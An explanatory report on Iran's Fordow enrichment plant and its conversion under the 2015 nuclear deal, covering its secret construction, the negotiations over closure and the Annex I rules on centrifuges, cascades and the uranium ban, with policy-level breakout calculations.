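# Converting the Fordow enrichment site under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal

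## What was the Fordow plant, and what did the 2015 deal limit?

The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant is a uranium enrichment site inside a mountain near Qom, Iran. In September 2009 Iran disclosed it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Iran began enriching uranium there in December 2011. In July 2015 Iran and six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which Iran agreed to cap its whole enrichment programme and to stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran resumed enriching at the site, and American bombers struck it in June 2025.

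### Enrichment and breakout time

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope, or form of the element, that powers reactors and bombs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but behaves the same way chemically. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, some research reactors need nearly 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90 percent.

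Because the isotopes are chemically alike, enrichment plants separate them by mass. Operators first convert the uranium to uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas when heated, and feed the gas into centrifuges. A centrifuge is a tall, thin rotor that spins very fast. The heavier molecules, which carry uranium-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, operators pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back. The enriched product leaves one end of the cascade, and the waste, or "tails", leaves the other, typically still containing 0.3 to 0.4 percent uranium-235.

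Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Iran's first centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on a 1970s design that Iran obtained from a Pakistani smuggling network, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) puts the IR-1's capacity at about 0.8 SWU a year, calculated from output data in IAEA reports. It gives 6 to 10 SWU a year for the later IR-6, though the upper figure comes from Iranian officials and media.

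The work that a given job needs depends on three concentrations of uranium-235: in the feed (f), in the product (p) and in the tails (t). If F, P and T are the masses of each, then

F = P × (p − t) / (f − t)

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives the results for uranium enriched to 90 percent with tails of 0.4 percent, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. The table lists these results with the amount of feed, which is calculated from the first formula.

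| Starting material | Feed per kg of 90 percent uranium | SWU per kg of 90 percent uranium | Share of the total work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711 percent) | 288 kg | 170.4 | none |
| 3.67 percent | 27 kg | 63.3 | 63 percent |
| 19.75 percent | 4.6 kg | 17.7 | 90 percent |

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. By the time centrifuges have enriched it to 20 percent, they have removed about 136 of those 140, so going from 20 percent to the 90 percent used in weapons takes far less work than getting to 20 percent.

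Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to do so. The usual benchmark is the IAEA's "significant quantity", 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, estimated that Iran's breakout time in 2015 was two to three months and that the deal would lengthen it to roughly a year.

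These estimates cover only the uranium. A state would also have to convert the UF6 to metal, shape it and build a working device. The Washington Institute reports that some think this work would take Iran two years, while others think most of it is already finished. The benchmark is also approximate, because a skilled designer can use less than 25 kg, and a programme that has never made 90 percent uranium may run into problems that the calculations leave out.

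### The plant near Qom

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), one of the agency's regular reports on Iran under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), places Fordow about 20 km north of Qom. Its depth is less certain. Khlopkov (2025), in *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists*, gives 80 metres without naming a source. Michigan Public (2025) reported nearly 90 metres of rock, and Scientific American 260 to 300 feet (about 80 to 90 metres). But Rathbone and Clover (2025), in *The nuclear mountain that haunts Israel*, put the plant half a kilometre down, and Iran International's *Iran’s sensitive nuclear sites buried half a mile underground, Grossi says* (2025) reported a still larger figure from the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, for Iran's most sensitive sites in general. The figures may differ partly because some measure the rock directly above a hall and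 others the distance to the summit. Eighty to 90 metres is the common estimate and a reasonable one to use, but it is not a surveyed measurement.

Even the low figure makes Fordow deeper than Natanz, Iran's larger enrichment site, where the main centrifuge halls lie only eight metres below ground, according to *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Hannah, 2022). Days after the American strikes of 2025, Grossi said that nobody could yet fully assess the damage underground (UN News, 2025).

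Iran told the IAEA about the plant in a letter of 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been building a secret enrichment site near Qom. The letter described a pilot plant for enrichment up to 5 percent and cited Iran's right to protect sensitive facilities by "passive defense systems". In October Iran added that it had wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" so that enrichment could continue after an attack on Natanz. It said its atomic energy organisation had received the site, one of several protected centres, in the second half of 2007, and that construction of the plant started then.

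Inspectors who visited on 26 and 27 October found a plant at an advanced stage of construction. It had room for 16 cascades and about 3,000 centrifuges, but no centrifuges were installed yet. The layout matched the design information that Iran had just handed over. However, commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, which did not fit well with Iran's dates. In 2003 Iran had agreed to report any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. It stopped applying that rule in 2007 and presented its 2009 letter as a gesture of cooperation, but the IAEA held that Iran could not drop the rule on its own. Even by Iran's dates, the notice came about two years late. The IAEA also said the disclosure reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants under construction.

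Iran's original purpose for Fordow remains in dispute. *Figuring Out Fordow*, a 2009 analysis from the Federation of American Scientists, called the plant far too small to supply power reactors and also too small to be of great use to a weapons programme. The analysts thought it might be one of several secret plants, the others not yet found. Their reasoning on weapons rested on a low estimate of how well Iran's centrifuges worked, which the Institute for Science and International Security criticised in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*. Under that estimate, 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges would take about a year to make one bomb's worth of uranium from low-enriched feed, or four years from natural uranium. Iran Watch's later figure of 0.8 SWU per centrifuge shortens those times to about nine months and two years.

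Documents on Iran's nuclear programme that Israel seized in 2018 provided much stronger evidence. Albright, Pabian and Stricker use them in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* to argue that construction began as early as 2002, under a military programme, and that the plant was meant to enrich low-enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one or two bombs a year. That output is plausible for a plant of this size, since 3,000 centrifuges at 0.8 SWU each, fed with 3.67 percent uranium, would yield enough for about 1.4 bombs a year.

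Albright and his co-authors report details of the first inspection that were not public at the time. In one of the two halls, workers were stripping out the cascade piping and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where UF6 enters the cascades. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the feed. Some inspectors suspected instead that the feed area had been designed for highly enriched uranium. Containers for that material have to be small, because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction, and an area built for them would have no room for the large tanks of natural uranium that a civil plant uses. Albright and his co-authors concede that not everyone accepts this reading and that some evidence contradicts it. Iran denies that it ever designed the plant for anything but low-enriched uranium.

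Iran's declared purpose for the plant also changed. In the 2009 letter, Iran described enrichment up to 5 percent. By January 2012, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2012), it had declared that the plant would enrich to both 5 and 20 percent. Iran gave the agency an initial design declaration and three revisions, with differing purposes, and in November 2015 the IAEA was still asking it to explain the change.

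The finished plant had two wings, which the IAEA calls Unit 1 and Unit 2, with eight cascades in each. Enrichment began in Unit 2 on 14 December 2011. Iran ran UF6 it had already enriched to about 3.5 percent through pairs of linked cascades to bring it up to 20 percent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014) records that Fordow had turned 1,806 kg of low-enriched UF6 into 245.9 kg enriched up to 20 percent by 20 January 2014. About two thirds of UF6's mass is uranium, so by the ratios in the table, this was slightly more than enough for one bomb if Iran had enriched it further. Iran said it wanted the material as fuel for research reactors.

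On that day an interim agreement with the six powers took effect. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, unlinked the paired cascades and fed them natural uranium instead. It also diluted some of its 20 percent UF6 and converted the rest to oxide. Fordow made another 364.6 kg of UF6 enriched up to 5 percent before Iran stopped feeding the cascades on 25 October 2015.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015), dated 18 November, lists 2,710 centrifuges installed at Fordow, all IR-1s, before Iran began to remove them under the deal, and 2,452 on 15 November. Accounts of the deal often give a figure of about 3,000, which is close to the plant's design capacity of 2,976. Only four of the 16 cascades, with about 700 machines in total, had ever enriched uranium. The other 12 had never held any UF6, which later mattered for the choice of cascades to convert.

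### The limits of 2015

Iran agreed the JCPOA in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union (The Iran Primer, *The Final Deal*, 2015). It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Most of the limits ran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first required steps. *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, sets the main numeric caps. For 10 years Iran could run no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant, where it had installed 15,420 IR-1s and 1,008 centrifuges of a more advanced model. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. In late 2015 it held about 8,300 kg of UF6 enriched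 up to 5 percent.

The estimate of a one-year breakout follows fairly directly from these numbers. A stock of 300 kg of UF6 contains about 203 kg of uranium, enough to make 7.4 kg of 90 percent uranium with some 470 SWU. The other 20.4 kg needed for a bomb would have to be made from natural uranium, which would take about 3,470 SWU. At 0.8 SWU each, 5,060 IR-1s deliver about 4,050 SWU a year, so the total of 3,940 SWU would take a little under twelve months. This rough calculation ignores the time needed to rearrange the cascades and any machines Iran might bring out of storage. The cap on the stockpile more than doubled the work required, because with its old stock Iran could have started entirely from low-enriched uranium and needed only about 1,760 SWU.

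The calculation also assumes that Natanz does all the enriching. Iran had refused to give up Fordow entirely, but the deal banned enrichment, enrichment research and any nuclear material there for 15 years. It let Iran keep no more than 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at the site, in one wing. Iran was to work with Russia to produce stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of elements with uses in medicine and industry, in two of the six remaining cascades, and the other four would end up idle.

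## Why was Fordow converted rather than closed?

Neither side got what it first asked for at Fordow. In 2012 the six powers wanted Iran to shut the plant, mainly because it would be hard to bomb. Iran had put it under a mountain for that reason and would not give it up. Over the next three years the powers reduced their demand to keeping uranium out of the site. Iran agreed on terms that left the plant open, with some of its centrifuges and a new civilian purpose.

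### The demand for closure

Iran and the six powers resumed talks in Istanbul in April 2012, then met in Baghdad in May and Moscow in June. BASIC's *Moscow talks leave both parties frustrated* sums up the powers' proposal as "stop, shut, ship": Iran would stop enriching to 20 percent, shut Fordow and ship its 20 percent uranium out of the country. Iran answered with its own five-step plan, and both sides revised their offers the following year. The table gives the terms as they appear in the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*.

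| Date | Proposal by | Terms affecting Fordow | What Iran would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2012 | Six powers | Iran shuts the plant and stops enriching to 20 percent | Fuel and safety help for the Tehran Research Reactor, medical isotopes, parts for civilian aircraft |
| Mid-2012 | Iran | None | Recognition of its right to enrich, an end to sanctions |
| April 2013 | Six powers | Iran suspends all operations, with the possibility of resuming them later, and stops enriching to 20 percent | The 2012 items, sanctions relief on precious metals and petrochemicals, no new nuclear sanctions |
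| April 2013 | Iran | Iran installs no more centrifuges and suspends enrichment to 20 percent | Recognition of its nuclear rights, an end to all sanctions |

In Moscow, the Iranians were prepared to discuss 20 percent enrichment but refused the other two conditions, Al-Monitor reported. Iranian officials objected that the package offered neither sanctions relief nor recognition of a right to enrich, according to Arms Control Today's *P5+1 Revises Proposal Ahead of New Talks*. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, called the exchange "peanuts for diamonds" in Al-Monitor's *Closing Iran's Nuclear File* (2013).

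A better offer might have answered those complaints. Fordow was harder to resolve because the powers objected to the very protection from attack that Iran valued. The Arms Control Association explained at the time that enrichment there particularly concerned the United States and others because the mountain would make a military strike difficult. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told Reuters that he saw no justification for closing a secure plant that the agency was already monitoring. He said Iran had spent "a lot of money and time to have a safe place".

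Arms Control Law's *You want us to do what now?* (2012), a blog post that quotes Soltanieh, goes further. It argues that the demand brought the threat of force into the talks, since Iran was being asked to give up the one enrichment plant that its adversaries could not bomb. In the post's account, only Fordow's location inside a mountain could explain why the powers had singled it out, because inspectors covered both Natanz and Fordow, and Iran could have stopped enriching to 20 percent at Fordow and continued at 5 percent. The argument is mostly persuasive, but it leaves out that Iran had built Fordow in secret and had given the IAEA shifting accounts of its purpose, which gave the powers some reason to distrust the plant regardless of its location.

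Israel's position made the demand to close Fordow more urgent. Inter Press Service's *U.S.-Israel Deal to Demand Qom Closure Threatens Nuclear Talks* (2012) attributed the demand to an understanding between Washington and Israel. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, had long warned that Iran could move centrifuges into Fordow, out of Israel's reach. A spokeswoman for the US National Security Council said she knew of no explicit agreement, but that the two governments consulted so closely on Iran that they did not need one.

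The powers began to give ground in early 2013. In mid-February Western officials were still telling Reuters that the United States might relax its restrictions on paying Iran in precious metals if Iran closed Fordow. In March Singh (2013) complained in *Is Iran Out-Negotiating the Obama Administration?* that Washington was offering "more for less", meaning more sanctions relief for fewer concessions. By April the powers were asking only for a suspension, a weaker demand because Iran could later restart the intact plant. This moved them towards an agreement in which Fordow continued to exist. Even so, Iran offered only to stop installing centrifuges there and to suspend 20 percent enrichment, and the April talks ended without a date for another meeting.

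### From closure to zero enrichment

Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election in June 2013, and a new negotiating team under his foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, concluded the interim agreement that November. The agreement froze the programme while the parties negotiated a final deal.

Two weeks later, discussing what he wanted from that deal, President Barack Obama said that Iran did not need an underground, fortified plant like Fordow for a peaceful nuclear programme (Obama, 2013, *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session at the Saban Forum*). He also mentioned the heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and some of Iran's advanced centrifuges. He thought all three suggested that Iran wanted to be able to break out towards a nuclear weapon, and the question was whether Iran would roll them back.

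But Obama also rejected the argument that Iran must not enrich uranium on its soil, which he expected the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to make. He thought a modest programme under strict inspection would be acceptable. He did not believe that pressure alone would make Iran give in. He said even Iranian moderates would need a "dignified resolution", which he called a political requirement across the Iranian spectrum. He put the chance of a satisfactory final agreement at no better than even.

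These remarks left room for a compromise. Obama had said that Iran did not need Fordow for a peaceful programme, but he had not said that it had to get rid of the building. If Iran could enrich at Natanz, the powers could insist on no enrichment at Fordow without asking Iran to abandon enrichment altogether.

On 7 July 2014, while negotiators were meeting in Vienna, Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, gave a speech to senior officials that made closure still harder to agree on. "They say you must not have a place which we cannot strike," he said, as translated in *Iran's Leader Reveals Nuclear Secrets* (HaghighatNejad, 2014), and he called the demand ridiculous. The account on Khamenei's website, *Audience accordée aux responsables de divers appareils administratifs et militaires* (leader.ir, 2014), adds that he trusted his negotiators not to bargain away the country's rights or the people's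 dignity. In another address, to staff of Iran's atomic energy organisation, he said that none of the country's nuclear achievements could be shut down, according to a digest of Iranian news by the Critical Threats Project, an American research group.

Khamenei also disclosed figures from the confidential talks. He said the powers wanted to limit Iran to 10,000 SWU a year, while Iranian officials put the country's needs at 190,000. A European diplomat told HaghighatNejad that the accuracy of the figures was astonishing and worrying. HaghighatNejad concluded that the speech left Iran's negotiators less room to negotiate. In a Reuters report carried by the Lincoln Daily News, one source took a more favourable view, saying that everyone now understood what was negotiable and what was not.

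Fordow also mattered little as a source of fuel when measured against the larger figure. With all 2,976 planned IR-1s running, the plant could have performed about 2,400 SWU a year, a little over 1 percent of what Khamenei said Iran needed. Iran could give up that output fairly easily, but by closing the plant it would have lost its investment, a site sheltered from air attack and, after Khamenei's speech, a good deal of face.

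Khlopkov, who directs the Center for Energy and Security Studies, a Russian think tank, describes a stalemate over Fordow. Iran had invested too much in the plant to accept its complete loss. Western governments insisted on zero enrichment there because the plant was less vulnerable to air strikes than Natanz. They also rejected a compromise that would have let Iran use the site only to test and develop advanced centrifuges. Khlopkov says there was a distinct possibility that disagreement over Fordow would prevent the whole agreement, whatever the parties settled on other issues.

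The objection to centrifuge research is easy to understand, because even a modest research hall could have restored Fordow's original capacity. At 6 to 10 SWU a year each, 350 IR-6 centrifuges could do 2,100 to 3,500 SWU of work a year, roughly as much as the entire plant could have done with IR-1s. The parties needed another use for the site that would involve centrifuges but not uranium, and that would not improve Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

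### The model from Siberia

Khlopkov traces the solution to the Electrochemical Plant in Zelenogorsk, a town in eastern Siberia. The plant has enriched uranium in gas centrifuges on an industrial scale since 1964. It has also made stable isotopes since October 1971 and now produces 95 isotopes of 19 elements. Centrifuges can separate the isotopes of any element that operators can feed in as a suitable gas, so Iran's IR-1 centrifuges could in principle do this too.

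*Electrochemical Plant (EKhZ) Production Association*, a profile from the American non-proliferation organisation NTI, confirms that the plant makes stable isotopes as well as handling enriched uranium. It adds that the site, then the closed city of Krasnoyarsk-45, once produced highly enriched uranium for Soviet nuclear weapons and has since converted fully to civilian use. That history appealed to negotiators looking for an honourable future for a suspect enrichment plant.

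The claim that Zelenogorsk inspired the Fordow arrangement still rests on an account Khlopkov gave at a conference in November 2025, ten years after the deal. He does not say who first proposed the idea or when. Some circumstantial evidence supports the claim. Western officials who described the option to the press in March 2015 mentioned zinc, xenon and germanium, all of which are on Khlopkov's list of elements that Zelenogorsk separates. Russia also became Iran's partner in the conversion. But any country that knew how to make isotopes in centrifuges might have suggested the same elements, so the overlap does not show that the idea was Russian.

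The technical bargaining ran largely through two scientists, the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi. In an August 2015 interview translated by MEMRI, a group that monitors Middle Eastern media, Salehi said that he had asked for Moniz to join the American team and that Washington had agreed within hours. Salehi knew of Moniz from his own time as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Moniz told PBS in 2026 that his team had used the time difference between Switzerland and California to have American scientists analyse proposals while the negotiators were off duty. This support allowed the two sides to work through arrangements far more detailed than simply keeping a site open or closing it.

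Zelenogorsk was an imperfect model for Fordow because it makes isotopes alongside its uranium work. A plant making isotopes could also use its centrifuges for uranium, so the powers still needed an explicit ban on uranium at Fordow.

### Centrifuges without uranium

The public first learned how far the American position had moved from the Associated Press report *Iran may run centrifuges at fortified site*, published on 26 March 2015. Western officials told the agency that the United States was considering letting Iran run several hundred centrifuges at Fordow, under inspection, on elements other than uranium. One official said the discussions focused on 480 machines. In return, Iran would run fewer centrifuges at Natanz and accept limits on research and development. The officials stressed that this was one of several options.

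A senior US official declined to discuss the proposal but said the goal since the beginning of the talks had been to convert Fordow so that it did not enrich uranium. This may be accurate if the official meant the talks that followed the interim agreement. In 2012, however, the six powers asked Iran to shut the plant. The Associated Press also reported that the United States and its allies had originally wanted Iran to remove all the centrifuges.

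The United States had also raised the number of centrifuges it would accept. It had first wanted Iran to run no more than 500 to 1,500 in total. A year before the report, American officials had floated 4,000 as a compromise, and by March 2015 the two sides were close to agreeing on 6,000 at Natanz alone. Critics therefore saw the Fordow proposal as another concession. Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accused the administration of seeking "any deal for a deal's sake". Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, considered even 6,000 centrifuges a large number and said of the hundreds more proposed for Fordow that "every machine counts".

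Together, 480 IR-1 centrifuges could perform only about 384 SWU a year. Starting from the stockpile that the final deal allowed, they alone would have needed about ten years to make enough uranium for one bomb. David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security accepted that a few hundred centrifuges would not be a huge threat at another site. But he objected that keeping them at Fordow would preserve the infrastructure and give Iran a head start if it decided to enrich uranium there again.

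Iran and the powers announced a framework agreement in Lausanne, Switzerland, on 2 April 2015. According to a White House summary described in the Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal*, Iran would cut its installed IR-1 centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium at Natanz. The others would stay at Fordow for research, and some would separate elements other than uranium. The association put the number at Fordow at roughly 900, but subtracting the summary's two figures gives 1,044, which is also the number in the final deal. The framework also barred Fordow from processing any uranium, according to Scientific American's *Iran Nuclear Deal Poses Scientific Challenges*.

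By letting the centrifuges stay at Fordow, the powers risked at most about two months of breakout time. If all 6,104 IR-1s had been enriching uranium, Iran's breakout time under the final deal would have been a little under ten months instead of a little under twelve. The risk was smaller still because Iran would have needed time to reconnect the Fordow centrifuges to a uranium supply. For a government that wanted a full year's warning, this was a real drawback, but a small one compared with losing the agreement.

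Each government could now give its own public a defensible account. The Americans could say that Iran would stop enriching uranium at Fordow. On 6 April, Moniz said that any centrifuges left there would make medical isotopes, in an international centre that would also do experimental physics research. The Iranians could say that they had not closed Fordow, that it would keep centrifuges and that foreign scientists would work there. The official texts allowed for both accounts. According to a comparison by the United States Institute of Peace, the joint statement by Zarif and the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, mentioned Natanz only as the one facility where Iran would still enrich uranium. The White House fact sheet gave far more detail on the limits at Natanz.

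Scientific American's *Iran Nuclear Deal Raises Hopes for Science* found some researchers in Iran and abroad cautiously optimistic about a physics laboratory at Fordow and the collaborations that might follow if sanctions eased. Their optimism helped Iran present the conversion as a gain in science and technology, although the framework did not yet specify who would do the research or pay for it.

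The agreement of July 2015 kept this basic bargain.

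## What did the deal require at Fordow, clause by clause?

Paragraphs 44 to 51 of Annex I, in the EEAS edition, set out the rules for Fordow. Most of them were to run for 15 years from Implementation Day, until January 2031. In the main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted its obligations as "voluntary measures", and the parties agreed that nothing in the deal should set a precedent for any other state.

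### The research centre

In paragraph 44, Iran agreed to convert the plant into a nuclear, physics and technology centre, with international collaboration in agreed areas of research. The paragraph has no deadline or end date. The Joint Commission, made up of Iran, the six powers and the EU's foreign policy chief, was entitled to advance notice of each project at the site.

The Commission had no right to approve or reject those projects. Under Annex IV, which lists its functions, it would "receive information" about Fordow but "review and approve" the design of the rebuilt reactor at Arak and any prototypes of new centrifuges. A member that disliked a project at Fordow could complain that it broke another rule of the deal, but could not stop it simply by withholding consent. The world powers had more control over equipment. Apart from some exceptions made by the UN Security Council, foreign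 suppliers needed approval to sell Iran goods on the international lists of nuclear and dual-use items, and a single dissenting power could block a sale. The Commission's work was confidential, so the public would not normally learn what Iran had told it about Fordow.

Under the EEAS's *Annex III*, on civil nuclear cooperation, scientists at the centre would make isotopes and use particle accelerators to study nuclear physics and nuclear astrophysics. Iran would ask the powers and other interested parties for proposals and hold an international workshop to review them. The goal was to have joint projects "within a few years".

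These commitments were weaker than those for Arak. The powers had to conclude an official document with Iran before Implementation Day defining their responsibilities at Arak, and a working group would help Iran rebuild the reactor. At Fordow, only Russia had a definite role, in the isotope work, and that depended on terms that Russia and Iran had yet to agree on, while nobody had promised to pay for an accelerator.

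### The ban on uranium

Paragraph 45 is much stricter. For 15 years Iran could not enrich uranium at Fordow, do research related to uranium enrichment there, or keep any nuclear material at the site.

Paragraph 40 reinforced the ban on research. Under it, Iran could test centrifuges with uranium only at the pilot plant at Natanz, and could run mechanical tests, which need no uranium, only at that plant and a research centre in Tehran. Iran therefore could not test advanced machines at Fordow, even without uranium. Such tests would have restored part of the research role that the powers had refused during the negotiations.

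The final text bans "nuclear material" at Fordow, a broader term than the one used when the parties announced the framework in April 2015. *Joint Statement by EU High Representative Federica Mogherini and Iranian Foreign Minister* (Mogherini and Zarif, 2015) ruled out any "fissile material" there. The same term appears in the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* and in *Secretary Kerry's Remarks on Nuclear Talks in Lausanne, Switzerland*.

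An isotope is fissile if neutrons of any energy can split it. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are fissile, but uranium-238 is not. Officials generally use "fissile material" to mean enriched uranium and plutonium, though lawyers could argue about whether natural uranium counts, because it is nearly all uranium-238.

The term "nuclear material" rules out that argument. Iran's 1973 safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which governs ordinary inspections, defines it as any "source material" or "special fissionable material". According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, source material includes natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, whether as metal, chemical compound or concentrate, but not as ore. Special fissionable material includes enriched uranium, uranium-233 and plutonium-239.

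The wider term mattered because an enrichment plant can start from natural uranium. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 8,100 kg of natural uranium, or 12 tonnes of UF6. If the deal had banned only fissile material, Iran might have claimed the right to store that UF6 inside the mountain, next to the remaining cascades. Under the final wording, Iran would have had to bring it in past the inspectors before enriching it there.

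The wording also made violations easier to prove, because inspectors who found a cylinder of UF6 at Fordow would not have to show that anyone had enriched it. But it prevented physicists at the future research centre from keeping even a small sample of natural uranium or thorium for their experiments. The April documents were only summaries, so the negotiators may have intended the wider ban from the start.

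### The 1,044 centrifuges

Paragraph 46 let Iran keep up to 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow for 15 years, all in one wing. The main text divides them among six cascades, which gives 174 machines per cascade. Two cascades, with 348 machines in total, were for stable isotopes, and the other four had the remaining 696.

| Cascades | Centrifuges | What Iran had to remove | Initial state | State once the isotope cascades were ready |
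|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for isotopes | 348 | Connection to the UF6 feed header and almost all UF6 piping | Awaiting new piping | Making stable isotopes |
| Two idle from the start | 348 | Links between cascades | Idle | Idle |
| Two spinning at first | 348 | Links between cascades | Spinning without uranium | Idle |

Iran had to disconnect the two cascades meant for stable isotopes from the main feed header, the pipe that supplies cascades with UF6. It also had to remove their UF6 piping, except for the dump line, which it needed to keep them under vacuum. The stated purpose was to prepare for a new layout suited to stable isotopes, but the work also cut the two cascades off from any supply of uranium. To enrich uranium in them again, Iran would have had to reinstall the pipes in view of inspectors. The pipes were nearby, because Iran could store them at Fordow under continuous IAEA monitoring.

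The two cascades used for isotopes also had to be ones that had never held UF6, and Iran had 12 of these to choose from. The negotiators did not record the reason for this rule, but it was probably to avoid the uranium that UF6 leaves inside machines and pipes. That residue could contaminate the isotopes. It would also make cheating harder to detect, because inspectors could treat any uranium in a clean cascade as evidence of a violation.

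Iran had to remove only the piping for "crossover tandem connections" from the other four cascades. This piping joins one cascade to another. Annex I does not identify the four, but the piping suggests they were the ones that had enriched uranium, because Iran had run those in linked pairs to reach 20 percent enrichment.

When two cascades are linked, gas leaving one can flow straight into the other. Without the link, operators have to collect the gas from the first cascade and load it into the second. Removing the piping therefore made enriching uranium to high levels slower and more conspicuous, though still possible. The IAEA was still watching for such links years later. *Iran has made 'substantial change' at nuclear site, says UN* (Johnston, 2023) reported Grossi's concern about a change Iran had made to two interconnected IR-6 cascades at Fordow without telling the agency in advance.

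These four cascades kept their connections to the feed header, and Iran had to remove feed and withdrawal stations only from the other wing. The cascades were in effect a small enrichment plant without uranium. At 0.8 SWU per machine, they could have performed about 560 SWU a year. Starting from 3.67 percent uranium, they would have needed a little over three years to make enough for one bomb. Since most of the equipment was still in place, the main obstacles to using them were the ban on uranium and the inspectors.

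Iran had to stop two of the four cascades immediately, but it could keep the other two spinning without uranium until the two isotope cascades were ready. The deal contains no technical reason for this. The reason may have been political, since the arrangement let Iranian officials say that centrifuges were still running at Fordow. It also gave Iran little reason to hurry with the isotopes, as Annex I set no date for stopping the last two cascades. Khlopkov puts the time between the first Russian-Iranian consultations and the start of isotope production at several years.

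The main text differs slightly from Annex I. Under the main text, the two isotope cascades would spin without uranium and the other four would be idle. Inspectors applied the Annex I version. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), issued on Implementation Day, lists two idle cascades and two spinning ones in addition to the two isotope cascades.

### The dismantled cascades

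Fordow had 2,710 centrifuges before dismantling began, so keeping 1,044 meant removing 1,666, or 61 percent. In April the White House had described this as "almost two-thirds". Some of the removed machines came from two surplus cascades, covered by paragraph 47, in the wing that Iran kept. Most came from the other wing, where paragraph 48 required Iran to remove everything it used for enrichment.

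Annex V, which sets the order of the steps, split the work into two stages.

| Deadline | Two surplus cascades in the remaining wing | The whole of the other wing |
|---|---|---|
| Before Implementation Day | Centrifuges, UF6 piping, valves, pressure sensors, frequency inverters | The same items, plus frequency converters and the UF6 feed and withdrawal stations |
| Within one year afterwards | Electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps | The same items, plus the blocks on which the centrifuges stood |

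Frequency inverters supply the high-frequency current that drives the rotors. Feed stations send UF6 into the cascades, and withdrawal stations collect the enriched product and the tails. Without this equipment, the empty wing could not enrich uranium even if Iran brought centrifuges back. The cables and cabinets mattered less, which may be why Iran had another year to remove them.

The United States and the EU would lift their nuclear sanctions only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had completed the first stage, along with similar steps at other sites. Building the research centre that was supposed to replace the enrichment plant was not a condition, so Iran had a strong, immediate incentive to dismantle the plant but no comparable incentive to build the centre.

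The two columns of the table differ on the mounting blocks, which Iran had to remove only from the wing it did not keep. In the wing it kept, the places for two more cascades could remain, so reinstalling machines there would have been easier.

Iran stored all the equipment in the table in Hall B of the main plant at Natanz, under continuous IAEA monitoring. This moved its surplus machines from its best-protected plant to one that was far easier to bomb. Iran could take them out only to replace failed or damaged centrifuges. It could not make new IR-1s while more than 500 remained in storage.

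### Spares and isotope production

Paragraph 49 allowed Iran to use machines from the four idle cascades as spares for the two cascades assigned to isotope production. That made 696 potential spares for 348 working machines. The IAEA had to confirm that a centrifuge had failed before Iran removed it, so Iran could not use repairs as a pretext for moving machines.

This gave the idle cascades a civilian use, and every machine Iran took from them would reduce the enrichment capacity left at Fordow. But Iran did not have to take machines from them, because paragraph 62 also let it draw on its stored IR-1s for replacements, and the wording does not clearly exclude Fordow. The idle cascades might therefore have stayed complete for the full 15 years.

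Paragraph 50 limited isotope production to 348 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Fordow. Without a cap, Iran could have built a large centrifuge plant, called it an isotope project and later used it to enrich uranium. The deal separately banned installing centrifuges at other locations, even for stable isotopes, which ruled out building such a plant elsewhere in the country.

The restriction to the IR-1 was just as important, because 348 IR-6s could have done roughly as much enrichment work as the whole original plant. Iran could test, modify and balance the isotope machines only at Fordow and at its declared centrifuge workshops, which the IAEA also monitored.

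### Inspections

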